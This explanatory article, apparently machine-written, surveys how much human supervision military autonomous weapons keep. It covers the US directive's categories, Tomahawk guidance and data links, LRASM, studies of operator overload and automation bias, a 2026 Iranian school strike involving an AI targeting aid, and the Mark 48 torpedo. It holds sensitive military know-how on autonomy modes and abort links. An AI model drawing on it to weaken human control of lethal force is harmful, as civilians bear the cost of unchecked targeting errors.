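# How much human supervision existing military robots keep, from cruise missiles and torpedoes to aircraft and spacecraft

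## What human supervision of a weapon means

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them for an armed force, with its own computer in partial or full control. These machines operate in the air, on and under the water, and in space. Some are unarmed and hunt for mines or watch a coastline. Others carry missiles, and some, such as the cruise missile and the homing torpedo, are themselves the weapon. Human supervision is whatever part people keep in choosing the target, approving the attack, watching it and, where the technology allows, calling it off.

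Weapons that operate with little human supervision have existed for decades. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence to the Second World War and target-recognition software to the 1970s. States have discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems" since 2013 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, but for most of that time they could not agree on what the phrase covers. Lundgren and Wood (2026) report in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the convention's expert group has now settled on a definition close to the American one. They consider the group's definition far too broad, since even an interceptor built only to hit missiles can kill people with falling debris.

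Human supervision of a weapon is hard to define partly because people may control one part of an attack closely and another part not at all.

### The steps of an attack

Military planners often split an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing where it is, and tracking means continuing to follow it. Targeting means deciding to attack it and choosing what to attack it with. Engaging means using the weapon, and assessing means judging the result. An engagement is the whole sequence for one use of force against one target.

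A soldier with a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from the firer after launch, spots a tank, works out where it is, and decides that it is hostile and worth a missile. Once the soldier has locked the missile on and fired, its seeker (the sensor that finds and follows a target) tracks the tank, and the missile steers itself into it while the soldier takes cover. The soldier then checks whether the tank is burning. The missile does the tracking and engaging automatically, while the soldier does the finding, fixing, targeting and assessing. If software on a surveillance drone spots the tank instead and a gunner does everything else by hand, only finding is automatic, but that step is what brings the tank to the gunner's attention.

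Lundgren and Wood are far less troubled by automatic tracking of a target that a person has already identified than by a machine that finds the target and then hands it to a person to follow. Their reasoning seems sound, because identification comes first and a mistake there carries into every later step. Boulanin and Verbruggen organised their survey by function for a related reason. They consider the word "autonomous" imprecise, perhaps meaningless, as a description of a whole system.

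A machine that finds targets itself usually does so by matching what its sensors pick up against a target profile, a stored signature that its software treats as a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the examples of shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. In 2017 such software worked fairly well on large military objects against a plain background, but its performance deteriorated quickly in clutter or bad weather. It could not detect whether civilians were nearby.

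### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known terms for human supervision come from the campaign against autonomous weapons. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, whose scheme Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce, distinguished three relations between person and weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets, and no person is able or expected to step in.

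A weapon with a human "in" the loop does not attack if the operator hesitates, faints or loses the radio connection, whereas one with a human "on" the loop attacks anyway.

The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is harder to draw. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector, and classes the human as out of the loop even though a commander can switch the gun off. It classes the American ship-defence gun Phalanx the same way, because no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. Boulanin and Verbruggen class defensive weapons of this sort as "on the loop" because people do supervise them. The two sources describe the same arrangement but disagree about whether a human veto counts if it comes too late to use.

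### The American categories

The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise it. The directive binds only the department, but its definitions are used well outside it.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance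 (steering in the last stretch of flight), as long as the operator still chooses the target. The 2023 text uses "operator" where the 2012 definitions used "human operator", but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The US directive's categories don't correspond exactly to the loop terms, because the directive sorts weapons by who selects the target and the loop terms describe whether a person must approve the attack or can halt it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on a website for national security law, roughly equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and treats operator-supervised as closest to "on the loop". *Warfare* instead treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. Neither pairing fits fire-and-forget missiles. The directive lists them as semi-autonomous because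 an operator selects the target, but in loop terms a human is in the loop only until launch, and nobody can intervene afterwards. Some homing missiles lock on only in flight, and the directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if firing procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

An operator may also select a target group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose which tank to attack. Under the directive, a general class of target or a model of tank does not count as a specific group. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that a person selected them in any useful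 sense, and the directive does not settle the matter.

The umbrella term "autonomous weapon system" is also ambiguous, because it covers both weapons that an operator can stop during an attack and weapons that nobody can stop.

### Human judgment and the review

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though American officers have publicly claimed that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank, quotes two of them. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that policy required him to keep a human in the decision to fire. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal force against people. CSIS states that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained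 such a rule. The 2023 revision of the directive did not add one.

The directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person may exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. For example, a captain exercises some judgment by switching a ship's defences to automatic for an hour in waters that the crew has checked for airliners. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately loose because the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings. The obvious objection is that nobody can show a level to be inappropriate without a definition of an appropriate one.

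Some of the directive's other conditions are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. The services must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary trying to defeat it.

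An autonomous weapon must also pass a senior review, with three officials approving it before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The rule applies to new autonomous weapons, to existing weapons modified to become autonomous, and to approved weapons whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

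Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the user intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual defence, and that select only materiel targets (objects, as opposed to people).
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel targets only.
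4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement and legal checks. Together, the exemptions favour weapons that defend against objects and have an operator who can intervene. An autonomous weapon for use against people never qualifies for an exemption, and neither does one that searches enemy territory for radars to attack.

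The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (the text mentions laser and wire guidance), mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that is not a weapon system. The excluded weapons vary widely in how much human supervision they receive. A missile that a soldier steers all the way to the target is about as closely supervised as a weapon can be, while a mine waits, senses and explodes with nobody watching. Lundgren and Wood point out that landmines meet the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive lists them as exceptions regardless of how closely they are supervised.

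By 2022, according to CSIS, no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review. CSIS takes this as proof that the review is demanding. It may also suggest that most of what the services wanted to build qualified for an exemption or counted as semi-autonomous.

### What a machine can do, and what its users let it do

Many disputes about particular weapons come from confusing what the machine can do, which mode its users have set, and which modes policy allows them to choose. The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, show how much these can differ.

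According to Just Security, the Altius could by some measures count as an autonomous weapon. Linked through Anduril's Lattice software, the drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate to hunt as a group. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Operators in the field have apparently kept more control. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The same aircraft is therefore capable of nearly full autonomy, marketed with a human on the loop, and reportedly used with a human in the loop. The last two descriptions rely on Anduril's own account.

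The directive's wording makes such cases hard to classify. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, and a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend* it to do. A drone with a capable computer and cautious operators seems to fit both definitions. The review rules resolve part of this. A weapon with both kinds of mode needs approval as an autonomous weapon unless another exemption applies, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. But outside observers can rarely see which mode a weapon is in. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British Parliament, notes that reports of lethal autonomous weapons in use are highly contested, in part because nobody can establish which mode the weapon was in. It describes offensive uncrewed weapons that fire without human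 authorisation as technically possible, with reported cases rare and disputed.

### What SIPRI counted in 2017

The most thorough public count of such capabilities is nine years old and is most useful as a historical record. By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen had recorded 381 military systems with some autonomous function, in service or under development in twelve countries. Of these, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and it was unclear whether the other 11 did. The most common use of autonomy was movement. Autonomy supported at least part of targeting in 154 systems, which divide as follows.

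| Role of the targeting software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Aids an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Aids an operator; unclear whether it can also attack alone | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets for others, on an unarmed platform (one of them of unclear status) | 24 |

Most of the 49 weapons protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and their users reserved the automatic mode for when a human would be too slow. The only offensive weapons the survey found that could search and attack on their own were loitering munitions, aircraft that wait over an area for a target and destroy themselves when they hit it. Four operational models could do this, including the Israeli Harpy.

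The figures come from open sources, including company brochures, press reports and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system but often could not. They counted types of system, so a gun on hundreds of ships counts as much as a prototype. They also left out guided munitions, including cruise missiles and torpedoes, because covering them would have required a separate study. The total of 49 is therefore not an estimate of how many kinds of weapon could attack on their own in 2017.

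The omission matters because an earlier list consisted largely of such munitions. In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin named weapons that already worked without direct supervision: Phalanx, the Patriot air defence missile, the CAPTOR mine that launches a torpedo, cruise missiles, other fire-and-forget missiles, and ordinary mines. He argued that a human was still in charge of all of them and responsible for them. Arkin also asked what level of control people meant when they promised to keep a human in the loop. The human might confirm each shot, or only give an order to take a position with whatever force is necessary.

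### Quarrels over loops and levels

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Arkin, arguing that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring label, like "green" on a polluting product, that doesn't tell people what the human does. The paper covers AI decision systems in general, including those in medicine, finance and war. It traces the confusion to two meanings of "loop". Someone whom colleagues keep in the loop receives information but need not act on it. In a control loop, a controller receives signals from sensors and sends instructions to machinery. The paper suggests that people assume the human is part of a control loop, when often the human is only kept informed. It also cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans combined with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. If that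 holds for weapons, adding a person to approve targets does not guarantee better choices. Operators may accept the machine's recommendations without looking for contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

The best defence of the term is in the same paper. Wilson and colleagues concede that robotic control loops are real loops, and their example of a proper human in the loop is a person connected to a machine's sensors and actuators. An armed drone with a working data link (the connection between weapon and operator, by radio, satellite, wire, fibre or sound) fits that description quite well. Wilson and colleagues also consider it a serious design question whether a machine waits for an instruction or acts unless halted, which is the difference between "in" and "on" the loop. The terms are therefore useful for weapons, provided that someone also specifies which decision the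 loop covers and whether the link still works when it is needed. The criticism applies more strongly to software that gives a commander a list of targets, where a person may be "in the loop" but see little beyond the machine's own summary.

Numbered levels of autonomy, such as the British Ministry of Defence's five-level scale from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", have drawn a different complaint. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dismissed the effort to define levels as a waste of time and money. In a passage quoted by Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Board objects that levels add to fears of unbounded autonomy and distract from the fact that every such system combines humans and machines. It held that no weapon is fully autonomous, just as no sailor is. The Board preferred to treat autonomy as the automation of a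 particular function within programmed limits, according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists.

The Board was also pressing the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively, so it had a reason to want calmer language. The sailor comparison is weaker than it seems, because a missile that has left its tube cannot question an order partway through, as a sailor can. Still, a single number for a whole weapon does hide which step is automatic. Lundgren and Wood partly defend levels by keeping the level as one entry in a longer description that also states the functions concerned, the class of target and whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal. However, they leave each user to define the scale, so one ministry's "level three" may not match another's.

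### Five questions to put to any weapon

Descriptions of particular weapons are more useful than labels if they all answer the same questions. These five questions cover what the loop terms and the American categories each leave out.

1. **How narrowly does a human define the target?** A person may pick out one ship, a particular convoy, a type of radar, or anything that moves in a sector. The wider the description, the more of the choice passes to the target profile.
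2. **When is the last human decision?** It may fall a second before impact, at launch, or weeks earlier when someone lays a mine. The longer the interval, the more the scene can change.
3. **Can anyone stop the attack?** This takes a data link that works, an operator who can see what is happening, and enough time to react. A weapon with an abort command and a jammed radio has no abort command.
4. **For how long, and over what area, does the weapon act alone?** A missile that searches a small patch of sea for some seconds gives chance far less room than an aircraft that circles a province for hours with the same software.
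5. **What makes it stop by itself?** Fuel runs out, a timer expires, or the weapon reaches a programmed boundary. Designers also have to decide what it does on lost link, when the data link fails: it may turn for home, circle and wait, destroy itself, or carry on with the attack.

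## Cruise missiles: the Tomahawk

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that carries a warhead and makes a single trip. American ships and submarines have carried one kind, the Tomahawk, since the 1980s. It flies low at about 880 km/h, and the land-attack versions can reach targets some 1,600 km away, a flight of nearly two hours. Nobody steers it on the way, which is why Arkin listed cruise missiles among the weapons that already worked without direct supervision. But a land-attack Tomahawk flies to a point on the map that people have given it, and doesn't look for a target itself.

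### A land-attack mission from start to finish

A Tomahawk mission starts when intelligence analysts identify a site and record what it is, sometimes years before anyone thinks of attacking it. When a campaign approaches, targeting staff nominate the sites that fit its aims and pick the exact point to hit. Imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders have traditionally taken part too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). People do all of this work, although software now assembles much of the material. The process ends in a set of coordinates and an order to attack them.

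Planners then draw a route around air defences and high ground, and choose places along it where the missile can check its position. Software does the calculations, and people review the result. The ship's crew loads the mission and fires when ordered. On the early Tomahawks, nobody could change the mission after launch.

After launch, the missile's main problem is determining its position. Its inertial navigation system measures each turn and acceleration and adds them up from the launch point. Small errors accumulate, so the estimated position drifts further from the true one the longer the missile flies. Satellite navigation corrects the drift, unless an enemy jams the signal.

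Terrain matching is an older correction method that needs no outside signal. An altimeter measures the height of the ground below at intervals, and the computer finds where that series of heights best matches a stored elevation map. The method needs hills and valleys, so it works poorly over the sea or a flat desert. Closer to the target, the missile can make a finer correction by comparing camera pictures of the ground with stored ones.

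This image matching checks only the missile's position, not what is at the target. The computer might use a stored picture of a road junction to work out that the missile is forty metres too far to the left, but it can't use the picture to determine whether the building beyond the junction is a barracks or a hospital. The missile dives onto its coordinates and explodes. Afterwards people judge the result, usually from satellite or drone pictures.

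People find and choose the target, approve the attack and assess the damage, while the missile flies itself there. Under the American directive, the missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target.

### What the data link added

The version that entered service in 2004, Block IV or "Tactical Tomahawk", has a two-way satellite link through which it sends its position and condition and can send a picture from its camera. According to the US Navy's public fact file, controllers can switch it to any of 15 alternative targets loaded before launch, or send it to new coordinates. It can circle while they decide, much like a loitering munition, except that a person still chooses the new target. Controllers can also call off the attack.

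Because controllers can redirect a Block IV Tomahawk, the last possible human decision moves from launch to some point late in the flight. Suppose a missile is on its way to a bridge and a drone crew sees a column of refugees stop there. Nobody could redirect an early Tomahawk, but the controllers of a Block IV can send it elsewhere if the crew's warning reaches them in time.

Controllers can use the link to intervene, but they are not required to. The missile needs no second approval before it dives, so the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. It can also finish its flight without the link, so jamming the link would leave the original order in force. Controllers also lack a pilot's view of the target, receiving only an occasional picture and a stream of position reports. These confirm that the missile is working but reveal little about who is inside the building. Controllers depend on other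 sensors and other people for that information, and on somebody having a reason to check again.

### Picking a ship out of the sea

Unlike a building, a ship can move while the missile is in flight. A missile flying at 880 km/h takes about 31 minutes to travel 450 km. In that time, a ship moving at 30 knots (56 km/h) covers about 28 km. If nobody knows which way the ship turned, it may be anywhere within about 28 km of its original position, an area of roughly 2,500 square km, or about the size of Luxembourg.

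The area depends heavily on how old the information is. If the reported position was already 15 minutes old at launch, the ship has had 46 minutes to move before the missile arrives, and the circle grows to about 5,600 square km. If somebody sends the missile a new position five minutes before it arrives, the circle shrinks to about 67 square km. Knowing the ship's course narrows the area further. These are worst cases, since few ships sail at 30 knots for long, but the missile's designers had to allow for them.

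The first anti-ship Tomahawk could search for a ship that had moved during the missile's flight. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, writes that the crew fired it along a bearing to an estimated range. If it found no target there, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached since launch. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classifies it as a "bounded search" autonomous weapon, meaning that people set the area and type of target and the missile attacks what it finds there.

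Work's classification seems right to me only if it is based on what the seeker could verify, not on what the crew intended. The crew did have a particular enemy ship in mind, which sounds semi-autonomous, as with other missiles that lock on in flight. In an empty ocean, a crew might be able to make sure that the seeker saw only that ship. But with 2,500 square km of busy sea to search, the crew could not guarantee that the first large radar echo would come from the cruiser and not a tanker.

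The Navy never used the missile in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Work gives no reason. The usual explanations are that crews rarely had good enough information about ships far beyond the horizon, that a stray missile might have hit a merchant ship, and that the Soviet fleet it was built to fight had largely stopped sailing. Work is more explicit about a later weapon, a small search missile for hunting mobile launchers on land. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders feared that it would hit the wrong thing, especially during longer or wider searches. A data link would have eased that fear, but it would have added cost and created a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

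The Navy eventually accepted that tradeoff with the Tomahawk. In January 2015, it hit a moving ship with a Block IV missile that had no seeker for finding ships. An aircraft sent the missile updates on the ship's position. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk, or Block Va, keeps the link and adds a seeker. Controllers can update the ship's position during the flight, so the seeker has a much smaller area to search. The Navy has published little about how that seeker distinguishes one ship from another.

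The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), by contrast, is designed to keep going if its network link fails. Lockheed Martin builds it, and American bombers have carried it since 2018 and naval fighters since 2019. It has a sensor that detects radio and radar emissions and an infrared camera for the final approach. Lockheed Martin says these make the missile less dependent on outside intelligence, network links and satellite navigation, all of which a capable enemy would try to jam.

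In *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, a New York Times article, John Markoff (2014) described a 2013 missile test off California. A bomber's crew directed the missile at first. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut contact, then picked one of three ships and hit it without human oversight. American officials have called the missile semi-autonomous because people select the target before launch. The two descriptions are compatible if the crew had specified one ship and the missile only recognised it among the three, but not if the crew had specified only a kind of ship. Outsiders can't settle the question because it is secret how detailed the target profile is and what the missile does when no ship matches it well.

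### One person, many missiles

The data link also created a new job, watching the missiles in flight and deciding which to redirect. A large attack may put dozens in the air. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, studied how many missiles one person could handle.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a two-screen simulation. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants' main task was to reassign them when urgent new targets appeared, while handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft rather than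 10 or 11.

The researchers also measured how much of the time participants were busy, and suggested that performance declines when they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In a 30-minute flight, that limit would allow 21 minutes of work, or a little over two and a half minutes for each of 8 missiles and less than 80 seconds for each of 16. This may be enough to reassign a missile, but it leaves little time to question whether the message describes the new target correctly.

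In related simulations, Cummings found that some participants became absorbed in answering instant messages, a secondary task, and left the missiles unattended. The errors in these experiments were therefore partly due to inattention, even though participants had the authority to intervene and a working link.

These simulations don't establish a fixed limit on how many missiles one person can supervise in real operations. The results depend on the screens, how often new targets appear and how much the software helps, and people in a simulation don't fear killing anyone. Better software would probably let one person supervise more missiles, but it would also introduce a different kind of error.

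### When the computer's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) reported that, in work on redirecting Tomahawks, operators' decisions became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The operators still had the final say, but they had stopped using it to check the recommendations independently.

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only their instruments. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Participants with the aid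 missed events that it failed to announce, and some followed its recommendation even when it contradicted their training and other, entirely reliable instruments.

Laziness is only part of the reason people don't check a machine's answers. If a machine is right 99 times out of 100, trusting it is usually sensible, and checking every answer would use up most of the time it saves. But the wrong answer looks like the others. Checking is also harder under time pressure, and it feels pointless after a long run of correct answers. Cummings has also argued that the interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting operators feel that the computer made the decision instead of them.

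Removing the computer would not obviously help, because people also make mistakes without one. According to one analysis that Work cites, target misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and he notes that people made most of those misidentifications. He expects AI to reduce them. He may be right, but the benefit depends on reviewers still noticing when the machine is wrong, and the experiments give reason to doubt that an approval button is enough to ensure this.

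### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the air strikes had begun at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. A resident told Amnesty that at around ten, staff had begun calling parents to collect their children.

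There is strong evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk. NDTV's *'Iran School Struck By Tomahawk, Israel Not Known To Have It'* reports that a researcher at Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public material, identified a Tomahawk in video of a strike on the compound next to the school. The researcher also pointed out that the United States was the only party to the war known to have them. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion about the school itself. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from a small advocacy site that quotes the mission's report, says investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two munitions hit the school, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission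 found that the building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections. Much of what follows therefore comes from anonymous sources describing an unpublished report.

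Counts of the dead differ. The Minab prosecutor's final figure, from April, was 156, including 120 pupils, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Earlier figures were higher. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* (2026) at least 175. The US government had not confirmed any toll when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) in March.

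#### Who chose the school, and on what data

People at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, set the coordinates. They used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times reported and Futurism's *US Military Investigating Whether AI Was Involved in Bombing Elementary School* cited. The individuals' names are not public.

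The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that satellite pictures show a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database targeting staff use. That database still listed the school as a Guard facility.

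The UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It is unclear how this fits with the account of an outdated entry on a list of facilities, though both could be true. The mission judged the failure to be worse than negligence and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

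Centcom's civilian-harm team also did not review Minab. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams help planners confirm that targets are military sites, and their reviews had become routine, though not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

#### The part that AI played

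Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff manage targets. Military Times reports that Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken hours, but much of that work now took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although staff had prepared many of those targets beforehand.

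Officials involved in the investigation said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this is a clear example of an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the intelligence.

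Former officers and others familiar with the campaign give a different account in Reed Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They thought the base was a fixed target from a list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. In their view, a machine might have done better, since even an internet search turned up the school.

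The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both attribute the false description to human intelligence work. The Los Angeles Times's account of what staff did with Maven deserves more weight because the newspaper spoke to people with direct knowledge of the investigation, while Albergotti's sources were mostly describing normal practice, less than three weeks after the strike. Neither account shows that AI decided to attack the school. Chennamkulath (2026) makes the same point in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* and reports the Centcom commander's statement that humans kept the final authority.

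#### An accurate missile and a false record

On the available evidence, the missiles worked as intended, flying to their coordinates and hitting the building that planners had chosen. Work argues that accuracy protects civilians. He notes that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim point, while modern guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less. The school stood less than 100 yards from the base, so an accurate missile might well have spared it if the aim point had been correct. Because the aim point was wrong, the missile's accuracy put the warhead inside the school.

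The data link offered little protection, because a controller could have diverted the missiles only if somebody had realised during the flight that the building was a school. Nothing in the records they had indicated this. Another approval just before impact would have had the same weakness if the person approving saw the same database entry. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their view, although the original mistake was several years older than the software.

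A second source of information would have been a better safeguard. It could have come from an analyst with recent pictures or a program that compared the target list with public maps. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. Bloomberg News reports that several targeting experts favour such automated checks, even as the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions. The checks would help most if staff investigated warnings and did not take the absence of a warning as approval to strike.

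### The five questions

The answers for the Tomahawk depend on the version, and those for LRASM are partly secret.

| Question | Land-attack Tomahawk with data link | Early anti-ship Tomahawk | LRASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | One point on the map | An estimated position and a class of target | Officials say that people select the target; the detail of the profile is secret |
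| When is the last human decision? | At launch, or later if controllers step in | At launch | At launch, or later while a link works |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | Yes, if the link works and somebody sees a reason | No | Not publicly clear; the missile can continue without contact |
| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | Up to about two hours, with no search for targets | About half an hour to a distant ship, then a search of up to thousands of square km | Not public |
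| What makes it stop by itself? | Impact or lack of fuel; losing the link does not stop it | Impact, or lack of fuel after a fruitless search | Not public |

The land-attack Tomahawk does as well as any weapon can on the first question, because a person has to name the exact spot to hit, as somebody did at Minab. A narrow description limits what the missile may hit, but it protects civilians only if it is also true, and the missile cannot check that.

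## Torpedoes and torpedo-firing mines: the Mark 48 and CAPTOR

A torpedo is a small underwater vehicle with a motor, a warhead and usually a sonar, which locates objects by sound. A homing torpedo has to search for its target because ships and submarines move, whereas a land-attack Tomahawk flies to a fixed location. The Mark 48 is the American submarine force's heavy torpedo, and its first version entered service in 1972. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 48* (2023), it weighs 3,744 pounds, including 650 pounds of high explosive, and all classes of U.S. submarine use it against ships and other submarines.

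A thin wire connects the Mark 48 to the submarine for much of an attack, so the crew can keep steering it after launch. CAPTOR, a Cold War mine with a torpedo inside, had no operator once it was in the water and could attack months later.

### How a crew fires and steers a Mark 48

A submarine's crew normally finds a target with passive sonar, which picks up sound without emitting any. Sonar operators classify the contact by its propeller and machinery noise. With a good recording, they can tell a warship from a freighter, and sometimes one class of warship from another, but a distant contact in a noisy sea may be hard to classify.

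Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. A slow ship nearby and a fast ship far away can produce the same series of bearings. The submarine therefore changes course, which shifts the bearing of a near ship much more than that of a far one. The crew then discards the combinations of distance, course and speed that no longer fit. Navies call this target motion analysis. The result is an estimate, and it becomes outdated when the target turns.

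The captain then decides whether to attack. *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes a torpedo that directs itself towards its target using "an operator-developed targeting solution", the crew's estimate of where the target is and where it is going. Before launch, the crew also enters presets, which are instructions the torpedo will follow on its own.

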